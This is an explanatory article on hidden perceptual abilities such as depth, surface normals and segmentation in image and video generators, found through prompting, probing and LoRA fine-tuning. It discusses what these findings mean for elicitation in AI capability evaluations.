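# Hidden perceptual abilities in image and video generators, and what they mean for testing AI capabilities

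## Image generators, perception tasks and capability tests

Image and video generators are AI models trained to produce pictures or footage, usually from a written description. Many can also estimate how far away things are, which way a surface faces, and where one object ends and the next begins. Their developers did not intend to train these perceptual abilities and did not advertise them. The abilities interest computer-vision researchers, and they matter for AI safety because testers have to find out what a model can do, including things nobody built it to do.

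Google sells Nano Banana Pro for making and editing pictures. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) gave it photographs and told it to paint a described object white and everything else black. It returned usable masks, which are images that mark which pixels belong to the object. Masks normally come from specialist software trained on large collections of hand-annotated examples. Someone judging the product by its pictures would have had no reason to list this skill among its capabilities.

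A model's intended interface is the way of using it that its developer offers and describes, such as entering a text prompt to get a picture. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a model's best performance on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score the same model gets with a stronger elicitation method.

### How generators make pictures

Most of the generators that researchers have examined for hidden perception follow one of three designs. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The first turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The second receives a mix of real photographs and generated pictures and classifies each as real or generated. Training pushes the first network towards pictures that the second classifies as real, and the developer discards the second network at the end. StyleGAN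 is a family of GANs known for realistic faces.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to photographs and having the network learn to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a text description. Stable Diffusion is the best-known open example.

Autoregressive generators build a picture one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the earlier ones, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word. Early versions predicted individual pixels, which is slow. Later ones such as VQGAN predict larger pieces from a learned vocabulary of image fragments.

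None of these training objectives contains a term for depth, shape or object identity. The pictures only have to resemble the training data. But a convincing picture of a room has to satisfy many constraints: the near chair hides part of the table, floor tiles shrink with distance, and shadows all fall away from the same lamp. A network could learn each regularity separately, but it might be more efficient to compute something like a depth map as an intermediate step and derive the rest from it. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the general idea as a long-standing conjecture that the ability to create visual content implies an ability to understand it.

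There are reasons for doubt. Generated pictures can satisfy a human viewer and still get the geometry wrong. *Generative Models* (Du, Kolkin and colleagues, 2023) cites work from the same year by Sarkar and colleagues showing that generators failed to reproduce projective geometry, the rules that govern how parallel lines converge and shadows fall. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that early attempts to use generative training as a foundation for vision lagged behind other methods. Du and colleagues also concede that even where a generator contains depth information, it remains unclear how the generator uses it when making a picture.

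### Perception tasks and their scores

Perception tasks run in the opposite direction: a picture goes in and a description of the scene comes out.

Depth estimation produces a depth map, an image in which each pixel's value gives the distance to the surface seen there. A single photograph does not determine that distance, because a toy car near the lens and a real car far away can fill the same pixels, so a model has to rely on what it has learned about the usual sizes of things. The most common score is absolute relative error (AbsRel), which is the size of the error divided by the true distance, averaged over pixels. The Gabeur paper includes an example from a photograph that one of its authors took near the Kinkaku-ji temple in Kyoto. The model estimated that one point was 13.71 metres away, and the distance on Google Maps was 12.87 metres, so the AbsRel at that point is 0.84 / 12.87,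 or about 0.065. (Some papers multiply AbsRel by 100 and would report 6.5.) Another score, delta-1, is the share of pixels where the estimate and the true distance differ by a factor of less than 1.25. This point counts toward that share because its factor is 1.07.

Most general image generators return a grey picture with no units. To score a picture, Di and colleagues first rescale and shift its grey values to fit the measured depths as closely as possible, then compute AbsRel. The fit therefore takes two numbers per image, the scale and the shift, from the correct answers. This makes a low AbsRel easier to get than when it is computed on distances in metres, so the two kinds of score should not be ranked together.

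A surface normal is the direction a surface faces at a given pixel, written as three numbers between −1 and 1. These can be stored in the pixel's red, green and blue channels. In the colour code that Gabeur and colleagues use, a wall facing the camera is light blue and a floor is light green. The score is the mean angular error, the average angle between the predicted and true directions.

Albedo is a surface's own colour, and shading is the pattern of light and dark that illumination creates on it. Separating them is hard because a white wall in shadow and a grey wall in sunlight can produce identical pixels, and labelled examples are scarce. Du and colleagues scored their generators' albedo and shading against the output of another algorithm, so the scores measure agreement with that algorithm, which may itself be wrong.

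Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to which object or class. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road or sky. Instance segmentation also separates objects of the same class, such as each dog from the others. In referring segmentation, a phrase such as "the stretching cat" describes the target. In reasoning segmentation, the model must first work out what the phrase refers to. For example, the phrase in one test item is "the source of the dairy we eat", and the right answer is a cow.

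The standard score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true masks divided by the number in either. Suppose the true mask has 10 pixels, the prediction has 8, and 6 coincide. The union is 12 and the IoU is 0.5. Benchmarks aggregate IoU in different ways. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages over classes. In the segmentation benchmarks discussed here, gIoU averages the IoUs of individual images, while cIoU divides the sum of all the intersections by the sum of all the unions, which gives large objects more weight. If a second image has 90 shared pixels and a union of 110, its IoU is 0.82. The gIoU of the two images is then 0.66, but their cIoU is 96 / 122, or 0.79.

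Counting is usually scored by mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of objects by which the count is off. An image generator has no natural way to return a number, so Di and colleagues prompted the model to draw one small red dot on each object, then counted the dots with a program.

That program is an example of a readout, the fixed rule that turns a generated picture into something a benchmark can score. Di and colleagues ran eight dot-counting rules over the same stored pictures from three generators, and the average MAE ranged from 5.07 with the best rule to 72.54 with the worst. The bad rules counted stray red smears or split single dots into several, so a poor counting score may have little to do with the generator. The choice of readout hardly mattered for segmentation, where four ways of turning Nano Banana 2's grey masks into black and white gave average gIoUs between 67.3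 and 68.8.

### Prompting, probing and fine-tuning

Prompting needs the least access, since anyone with an account can do it, and it doesn't change the model. But its results depend heavily on wording. On a 100-image sample, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 24.6 gIoU when Di and colleagues used a prompt that only named the object to segment, and 52.5 when they added a sentence specifying a white object on a black background. Most of this 28-point elicitation gap must concern the form of the answer, because the added sentence contains no information about where the object is.

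A failed prompt is hard to interpret. Some generators redraw the whole scene, so the mask no longer lines up with the photograph, and others return a tinted copy of the input. Every generator that Di and colleagues prompted for surface normals failed. Several produced maps with plausible colours but badly wrong directions, and the researchers could not tell whether the models had failed to follow the colour code or had been trained on too few normal maps.

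Probing requires access to the model's internals. A probe is a small predictor, often a weighted sum, trained on a frozen model's activations (the numbers its layers pass along) to see what they encode. If a weighted sum of activations predicts depth well on new pictures, the depth information was already there in a fairly direct form. A weak result is weaker evidence that the information is missing. Du and colleagues point out that probes usually read one layer at a time, and they think information about the scene is spread across the network.

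Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples and needs access to the weights, or a developer willing to run the job. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models, leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small correction beside them:

output = Wa + BAa

Here a is the activation entering a layer, and W is the layer's frozen weight matrix. Training changes only B and A, two thin matrices whose shared narrow dimension is called the rank. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues adapted, a square weight matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-2 pair holds 49,152, or 0.03% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. A rank-2 correction can shift a layer's output along only two directions. Du and colleagues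 extracted recognisable surface normals from Stable Diffusion with as few as 250 labelled images. In a separate test, their rank-2 adaptor increased the number of weights in the model by only 0.04%.

Even so small a change could have taught the model something, though the low parameter count limits how much. In *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets. Even a rank-1 adaptor for an 8-billion-parameter language model had 3 million parameters, almost ten times the 320,000 bits that, by the paper's estimate, one of its reinforcement-learning runs could supply. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) does report evidence from language models that LoRA keeps a tuned model closer to its pretrained knowledge than full fine-tuning does, which is some reason to think the tuning added little.

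Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions and desired outputs, and mostly teaches a model what to output and in what form. Gabeur and colleagues describe their tuning of Nano Banana Pro as teaching the model how to format its output. But their examples also contained correct depths and masks, so this description needs testing. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), a published recipe for turning open generators into perception models, favours heavy tuning that adapts the full transformer, the main body of the network. It also finds a trade-off between accuracy in perception and the quality of the pictures the model can still make.

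### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Papers on this topic use the term "zero-shot" in different senses. Di and colleagues mean prompt-only testing, where the model gets a text prompt and no further training. Gabeur and colleagues mean what is better called zero-shot transfer, because they tuned their model on the task but never on data from the benchmark used for testing. Their depth training used only computer-rendered scenes, while the test photographs were real. Their results are good evidence that the skill generalises, but no evidence that it existed before the tuning.

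Prompt-only results can also mislead, because the developer may have trained the model on the task before release. Qwen-Edit-2511, an image editor with downloadable weights, had an AbsRel of 5.6 (times 100) on a standard set of indoor scenes, about half that of the proprietary generators, which ranged from 11.2 to 13.1. Its technical report lists depth estimation among its training examples. Di and colleagues therefore treat its score as close to a supervised result, but say they cannot rule out similar training in the proprietary models, whose makers do not disclose their data.

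### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test general-purpose models for their capability to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and separately for their propensity to do so. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures only capability. Developers use the results to help decide whether to continue a training run, whether and how to release the model, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to guard the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the purpose as finding out whether a system is approaching or has passed a threshold that makes severe harm possible. Testers cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as checking whether the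 model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

Depth estimation is a good task for studying how capability tests go wrong because researchers can measure the right answers and, since the task is mostly harmless, share the results openly. It also has some direct relevance to AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for simulation tests of whether general-purpose vision models could let many more people misuse autonomous drones. It also calls for evaluation reports to document the elicitation procedure.

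Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. It lists five techniques, including better prompts, external tools and picking the best of several answers, none of which changes the model's weights. These techniques would probably have missed Nano Banana Pro's ability to produce surface normals, which it could not do reliably from a prompt but did after tuning. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot.

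Stronger elicitation can be harder to interpret, because a procedure that trains the model may create the ability it was meant to find. Du and colleagues raise this concern about earlier work that fine-tuned whole diffusion models to estimate depth, which left unclear whether the perception was innate or a product of the tuning. To check their own method, they gave the same LoRA training to a copy of Stable Diffusion's network with random weights. It failed to recover surface normals, so the adaptor could not have produced the result alone. The control leaves open whether the original network already represented surface direction or only had features that made it quick to learn. For a tester worried about misuse, this distinction may matter less than how easy the procedure is to run, since anyone with the weights and 250 labelled images can do it. The distinction matters much more when the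 developer keeps the weights and outsiders can only prompt the model.

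## Reading depth and surface shape out of early image generators

Most of the early evidence for hidden perception comes from Stable Diffusion, because anyone could download its weights and record its activations. Bhattad and colleagues, whose 2023 work Du and colleagues build on, had already found codes in StyleGAN's input space that yield depth maps and surface normals. Nobody had found such codes in a diffusion model, so researchers had to look for the information in other ways.

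### Linear probes and interventions

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 computes something like a depth map while it makes a picture. The model had learned from flat images, with no depth labels. They generated 1,000 pictures, each in 15 denoising steps, and recorded the activations at every step. The generated scenes had no physical distances to measure, so they took their labels from two other models. MiDaS estimated relative depth, and TRACER marked the most eye-catching object. They excluded pictures that were corrupted, explicit or violent, and those without depth, such as black-and-white comic art. That left 246 images for training the probes and 371 for testing them.

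The depth probe only multiplies the activations at each position in a layer by learned weights and adds them up. The layers where it worked best have 1,280 activations at each point of a 16 × 16 grid, so the probe has 1,280 weights there. Each of its outputs covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the finished picture. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for each step and for each of the 16 self-attention layers, which combine information from distant parts of the image.

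At the last step, the object probe reached an average Dice score of 0.85. Dice is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two masks, so a 10-pixel mask and an 8-pixel mask that share 6 pixels score 12 / 18, or 0.67. The depth probe had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.47. MiDaS depths have no physical unit, so the RMSE means little without a comparison. Chen and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights, and those probes reached at best a Dice of 0.30 and an RMSE of 0.95.

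Both scores had nearly levelled off by step 5, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. TRACER could not find objects in the noisy early pictures, and MiDaS failed until step 11, but this is a weak comparison if neither model was trained on noisy input. A better comparison is with the autoencoder, a separate network that compresses pictures into the form the diffusion network works on and later expands the result. At step 5, probes on the autoencoder's activations scored a Dice of 0.15, against 0.84 for probes on the diffusion network. Even on the finished picture, the autoencoder probes had a depth error of 0.84. So a linear probe finds much more depth information in the diffusion network than in the compressed picture itself.

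Chen and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information. They shifted an object's mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, and adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the frozen probe predicted the shifted mask. Generation then continued with the same prompt and starting noise. If the network did not use the information the probe had picked up, the picture should have changed little. Over 1,855 attempts, the median Dice between the requested mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object's old position. When they shifted whole depth maps in the same way, the median RMSE fell from 1.02 to 0.63. In a few hand-made cases, they added a second object to the depth representation. A matching object appeared in the picture and moved farther back as they increased its depth value.

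These results are good evidence that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses an internal encoding of depth to lay out its scenes. However, with an overlap of 0.69, control over the layout was far from complete, and changes made late in denoising could no longer move the objects.

### Matching points between photographs

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, matched points between photographs without training a probe. Given a point in one photograph, such as a cat's left eye, they looked for the corresponding point in another. They fed both photographs through Stable Diffusion 2.1, recorded the activations, and chose the position in the second photograph whose activations were most similar to those at the starting point. Because the network was trained only on noisy images, they first added noise to the photographs, and averaged the activations over several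 noise samples.

SPair-71k is a benchmark with 12,234 test pairs of images from 18 categories. A match counts as correct if it lands close enough to the right point, within a tenth of the longer side of the object's bounding box. Stable Diffusion got 52.9% right, averaged per image, while the best method trained on annotated matches got 55.3%. OpenCLIP, which learned from the same image collection as Stable Diffusion by pairing pictures with captions, got 38.4%. Tang and colleagues also compared two models trained without labels on ImageNet, a smaller collection. The diffusion model scored 46.3%, and DINO, a non-generative model, scored 33.9%. Differences in training data therefore don't explain the diffusion models' lead. The researchers used SPair-71k to choose the layer and the amount of noise, but choosing two settings can't teach a network which parts of two objects correspond.

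This may not be knowledge of three-dimensional shape. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested how well models matched points on the same object seen from different angles. Stable Diffusion was among the best models for very small changes in viewpoint and among the worst for large ones. On chairs photographed from different sides, it tended to confuse parts of the same kind, such as one leg with another. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the activations combine what a part is with where it appears in the picture, roughly "the chair leg on the right". That is enough for a good score on SPair-71k, where many photographs show objects in similar poses.

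### Shadows, materials and hidden parts

*A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper by Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, extended the list of properties with yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions in real photographs. The questions were whether region A is farther away than region B, whether B is A's shadow, whether B supports A, whether the two are the same material, and whether they are visible parts of one partly hidden object. People had already outlined the regions, so the probe only had to classify the relation between them and didn't have to find objects.

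For each question, Zhan and colleagues averaged the activations over each region and trained a linear classifier on the difference between the two averages, using pairs from 400 images. They used another 100 images to choose the layer and noise level, and tested on up to 1,000 others. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), or the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair. Random guessing scores 50%.

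| Question | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Perpendicular planes | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Same material | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| Support | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Object and its shadow | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Same object, partly hidden | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Which is farther | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |

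Stable Diffusion's weak results on material and occlusion match visible mistakes in its images. When it filled in masked areas of photographs, it sometimes blurred the boundary between two materials, and it once gave a partly hidden cat a new tail instead of joining up the existing one. Zhan and colleagues say the network may model these properties badly, or reading them may take more than a linear probe, but they don't conclude that the properties are missing from the network.

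The near-perfect depth scores are also somewhat suspect, because almost every model gets one. Zhan and colleagues kept only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and a probe can often tell which is farther using rules of thumb. When El Banani and colleagues tested for a full depth map instead, CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, did very poorly. Its maps seemed to rely on rough regularities, such as floor pixels being close. Stable Diffusion came a close second to DINOv2, and its maps showed details as fine as chair legs, which is much stronger evidence than a score of 99.6% on pairs.

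DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images by comparing different views of them, and it can't generate pictures. Its results mean that models can learn depth and surface shape through other kinds of training as well as by learning to generate images.

### How a probe can mislead

A probe is trained on examples labelled with the right answers, so it may learn the task itself. If a frozen network passed the photograph through unchanged, a large enough probe with enough examples would become an ordinary depth estimator, and its high score would reveal nothing about the network.

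In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this problem in language models. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes on those labels. The random labels follow no rule, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy on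 the real labels and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents this as the standard check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word one fixed random label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, and that the best solution to the task would be a lookup table with no learned parameters. The check is also awkward to apply to pictures, since patches of a photograph don't recur the way words do.

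Vision researchers have relied more on the random-weights control that Chen and colleagues used. It keeps the probe, the labels and the network's architecture the same and removes only what the network learned. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, points out that even random networks pass on much usable information, so the gap between the trained and random networks' scores matters more than the trained network's score alone. Chen and colleagues found a large gap, and a probe with 1,280 weights has little capacity to learn depth estimation from 246 pictures. Zhan and colleagues instead compared their results with random guessing, which is easier to beat. The comparison with other trained networks is stronger evidence for their case. With the same kind of probe, VQGAN scored 62.0% on perpendicular planes and Stable Diffusion scored 86.0%.

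A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained language models on data where a certain property was useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property from the activations. Only an intervention, such as moving the object's mask inside Stable Diffusion, can test whether the network uses the information. Tang and colleagues' matching method doesn't train a probe, so it avoids the problem of the probe learning the task itself, but it can't show that the network uses the information either.

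Researchers are still tightening these controls. A feature averaged over a whole region may include background, which can reveal the answer. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) probes eight frozen models for viewing direction. It takes most of its features from an 18-pixel square that lies inside the object in every view, and it uses the same noise sample for all views of a scene.

### Recovering surface normals with LoRA

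El Banani and colleagues avoided fine-tuning because a good score afterwards can reflect quick learning instead of existing knowledge. Du and colleagues accepted some of that risk in exchange for a method that works on any type of generator. They kept the generator and its output stage, added LoRA adaptors, and trained the adaptors so that the generator would output a map of the scene in place of the picture. For a GAN or VQGAN the training objective is:

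minimise over θ the average over z of d(G_θ(z), Φ(G(z)))

z is the random input, G(z) is the picture the original generator makes from it, and Φ is another model that labels that picture. G_θ(z) is the generator's output from the same input after the adaptor, with trainable numbers θ, is added. The distance d is usually the mean squared error, but for normals from GANs and VQGAN it combines the angle between the two normals with the absolute difference of their components. A diffusion model can take a photograph x as input, so for Stable Diffusion both G_θ and Φ receive x.

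Omnidata-v2, trained on more than 12 million labelled examples, supplied the labels for normals. ZoeDepth supplied the depth labels, and an algorithm called Paradigms supplied those for albedo and shading. An adaptor could therefore learn some of these models' biases along with the task. This table gives the errors on generated pictures, measured against the same models' labels. Du and colleagues also report FID for the face generators. It compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better.

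| Generator | Training pictures | FID | Normals, mean error | Depth, RMSE | Shading, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | Faces | 9.6 | 19.97° | 0.182 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN-v2 | Faces | 3.62 | 16.93° | 0.153 | 0.0110 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 2.19 | 15.28° | 0.134 | 0.0125 |
| StyleGAN-v2 | Bedrooms | – | 13.94° | 0.090 | 0.0074 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | – | 24.09° | 0.218 | 0.0119 |
| Stable Diffusion | Mixed | – | 16.63° | 0.118 | 0.0118 |

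Among the three face generators, those that make better pictures also yield more accurate surface normals and depth. Du and colleagues applied the same training to Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and the recovered normals improved along with the pictures. They take this as evidence that learning to make good images involves learning geometry. However, three face generators are a small sample, their architectures differ, and their shading errors are slightly larger where the pictures are better. The Stable Diffusion versions are a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture.

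StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet was the one clear failure. Its normals and depth captured rough shapes with artefacts, and its albedo and shading failed. The same architecture had worked on faces, so the architecture isn't the cause. Du and colleagues point to the poor quality of the model's images across ImageNet's many kinds of object. That fits their hypothesis, but faces are also an easier target, since the normals of one average face are roughly right for every face. Some of these scores also mean little on their own. The ImageNet model scored 0.0119 on shading, which is better than the face model's 0.0125, even though Du and colleagues rate the face model's shading as high quality.

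Stable Diffusion was tested on photographs from DIODE, a collection with real depth measurements. The adapted model's surface normals had a mean error of 20.31 degrees, compared with 18.90 for Omnidata-v2, the model that supplied its training labels. The adapted model had the lower median error, 12.54 degrees against 13.36. It therefore roughly matched Omnidata-v2 after training on 4,000 labelled images, although those images also came from DIODE. This was far from how Stable Diffusion was meant to be used, because the network took in a photograph and returned the normals in one pass, with no gradual denoising. A version that used the usual many-step process gave sharper maps but a larger error, 23.74 degrees.

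Du and colleagues then varied the number of labelled DIODE images and compared three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The figures are mean surface-normal errors in degrees.

| Labelled images | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | LoRA (rank 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.10 | 34.40 | 27.73 |
| 1,000 | 28.45 | 25.19 | 22.22 |
| 4,000 | 28.52 | 28.03 | 20.31 |
| 16,000 | 28.22 | 27.39 | 21.26 |

The linear probe hardly improved with 64 times as many labels. Either a weighted sum of one layer's activations can't express much more about surface direction, or this way of training the probe had reached its limit. LoRA can adjust many layers at once, which seems to help. In Du and colleagues' other tests, adaptors in only one part of the network did worse, and training never converged when the adaptors were only in the middle block.

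With 250 images, LoRA was only 1.4 degrees better than the probe, and most of its improvement came between 250 and 4,000 images. Some of that improvement may be the adaptor learning to express existing information in the right colours, and some may be new learning about surfaces. Neither the scores nor the levelling-off after 4,000 images shows how much each contributed. The rank-8 adaptor has 1.59 million trainable numbers, over a thousand times as many as Chen and colleagues' depth probe. A rank-2 adaptor has 0.4 million, the 0.04% of extra weights mentioned earlier, and still gives good normals.

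In the full fine-tuning column, the error fell to 25.19 degrees and then rose again with more data, even though training every weight can in principle reproduce anything an adaptor does. The cause is more likely to be overfitting or badly chosen training settings than anything about what the network contains. Someone testing a model's capabilities can't assume that training more weights gives better results, because full fine-tuning did worse than a tiny adaptor at every sample size.

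The same LoRA training failed on a copy of Stable Diffusion with random weights, but this shows only that labelled images and an adaptor aren't enough by themselves. A random network is a weak control because it lacks all useful visual features, including edges and textures that aren't specific to surface direction. A stronger control would be a well-trained network that had learned a lot about images but little about geometry. El Banani and colleagues' test of CLIP comes close to this. CLIP recognises objects well but gave poor depth and normals under the same probe that worked on Stable Diffusion, so general visual competence isn't enough, at least for a probe on frozen activations. Du and colleagues also trained DINOv2 with LoRA and an added linear output layer, and got a mean error of 19.74 degrees, slightly better than Stable Diffusion's.

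They also gave InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, the prompt "Turn it into a surface normal map", and it returned nearly the original photograph. A tester with only that interface would have recorded a complete failure, although closely related networks produced usable normals after a small amount of tuning.

Du and colleagues caution that nobody knows how the generators use this information when they make a picture. Chen and colleagues' interventions partly answer that question for depth in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but for normals, albedo and shading, the LoRA results show only that a small change is enough to extract them.

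### What video generators encode

Researchers have since probed video generators too. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) trains identical small readouts on frozen video generators and frozen vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, to compare what each encodes about object classes, individual objects and 3D geometry. *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the most detailed results. It examines Veo 3, Google's video generator, and Wan 2.2, whose weights are public.

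Their method resembles Tang and colleagues' treatment of photographs. They add noise to a video, pass it through the frozen generator once, and record the activations at one layer. The accompanying text prompt is always generic, for example "A video of a scene", so that it can't reveal the answer. They first compared activations without training anything. For each of 1,024 videos, they found the ten nearest neighbours using the generator's activations, then the ten nearest using a language model's activations for the videos' captions, and counted how many neighbours appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more for Veo 3 than for Wan 2.2, and for both generators the overlap was highest when noise was at 60% of its maximum. Earlier work on an older video generator, Walt, had found much weaker agreement with language models and concluded that such generators capture geometry but little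 meaning.

Trained probes gave similar results. On Something-Something V2, a set of short clips in 174 classes that include pouring something and pretending to pour it, a probe on Veo 3's activations was right 72.6% of the time. V-JEPA, a video model built for understanding, scored 72.2%, and the Walt-based model scored 59.7%. For depth in indoor scenes, King and colleagues report an absolute relative error (AbsRel) of 0.075, compared with 0.084 for the best earlier result from frozen video features. The error in estimating camera movement was 1.10, close to DINOv2's 1.08.

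Captions were harder to produce from Veo 3's activations. On COCO, a standard set of photographs, they scored 54.9 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people, while captions from SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text, scored 118.5. Doubling the input resolution and training at several noise levels raised Veo 3's score to 102.0. Testing only the first setting would have greatly underestimated how much the model encodes about small objects.

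The depth readout has about 23 million trainable parameters, so it can learn a lot about indoor rooms by itself, and its score of 0.075 is weaker evidence about Veo 3 than the same score from a linear probe would be. King and colleagues examine this problem for video classification, where an attention probe with 6 million parameters beat a linear probe with 1 million. They argue that if the extra parameters explained the gap, the larger probe should have won at every noise level. At 90% noise, it had almost no advantage in the early and middle layers. They think the finer information is scattered across positions in the frame, so averaging loses it but an attention probe can pick it out.

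The choice of layer also mattered. Veo 3's agreement with the language model has two peaks, with a dip halfway through the network, while Wan 2.2's has a single peak about a quarter of the way in. Anyone who tested Veo 3 at the layer depth that works best for Wan 2.2 would have underestimated Veo 3. Finding the best layer requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for Veo 3.

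## A diffusion model whose prompts hide what it has learned

The probing studies examined finished generators, so they do not show when an ability first appeared or how long ordinary prompts would have missed it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a very small diffusion model from scratch and tested it repeatedly during training. For part of that time, the model could make a kind of picture that it did not make when given an ordinary prompt for it, although nobody had trained it to hide anything.

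### One missing combination

Each training picture is 32 × 32 pixels and shows one circle, red or blue and large or small, at a random position. Park and colleagues trained the model on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and left out small blue ones. To make a small blue circle, the model has to combine a colour and a size that never occurred together in training.

The model's prompt is a short list of numbers that gives the circle's red, green and blue values and its size. The Decoder's *Study reveals AI models have hidden capabilities they can't access* incorrectly describes these inputs as text prompts. A separate classifier labels the colour and size of each generated circle.

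Park and colleagues plot the results in what they call concept space, which has one axis for each attribute. Here one axis runs from red to blue and the other from large to small, so the four kinds of circle sit at the corners of a square. They ask the model for small blue circles at successive points in training and plot the classifier's average labels, which form a path. If the model learns the missing combination, the path ends in the small-blue corner.

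They say a model has the capability to alter an attribute if it can start from any combination of attributes in its training data and produce the one that differs only in that attribute. The definition doesn't specify how someone gets the model to do this, so either an ordinary prompt or an edit to the model's internal state would count.

### Concept signal and the order of learning

The path rarely goes straight to its corner. Its shape depends on the concept signal, which measures how much the picture changes when one attribute changes:

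σᵢ = |∂G(z) / ∂zᵢ|

Here z is the list of attribute values, zᵢ is one of them, and G is the program that draws the picture from the list. Park and colleagues varied the colour signal by changing the contrast between red and blue. With a strong signal, red is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), so the red and blue channels each differ by 0.8. With a weak signal, the colours are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), so those channels differ by 0.2. The training objective penalises squared errors, so getting an attribute wrong adds more to the loss when that attribute has a larger effect on the pixels. The researchers measured learning speed as one divided by the number of training steps needed to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles. This speed rose with the colour contrast and with the size difference.

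Early in training, when prompted for a small blue circle, the model produces something close to one of its training classes. It makes small red circles if size has the stronger signal and large blue ones if colour does. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization. Later, the path of the model's outputs turns sharply towards small blue circles, and they suspected that this turn marks when the model acquires the ability to make them.

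Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, explain the order of learning with a much simpler network that only has to copy its input. Each training cluster lies along its own axis, at distance μₖ from the origin, and the test point combines all of these distances. For a one-layer linear network with very small starting weights, the output along axis k after training time t is approximately

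μₖ (1 − e^(−aₖt)), where aₖ = vₖ + μₖ²/s

Here s is the number of clusters, and vₖ is the variance of the data along the axis. With two clusters at distances 1 and 2 and a variance of 0.0025, the rates are about 0.50 and 2.00, so doubling the strength of a concept makes the network learn it about four times as fast.

The one-layer network can't reproduce the bend in the path, but a two-layer version does. At first many of its weights grow together, and some of them push the output towards the unseen combination. Then the weight for the strongest concept becomes large and suppresses them, and the output moves back towards a training cluster until the weight for the next concept grows. Yang and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the same circles and found the same bend. A bend can therefore arise just from the order in which a network learns things, so the evidence for a hidden ability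 has to come from the interventions.

### Getting small blue circles earlier

Park and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and used three methods to request small blue circles from each copy. They did this over five runs with different random seeds. The ordinary prompt used a greyish blue, (0.4, 0.4, 0.6).

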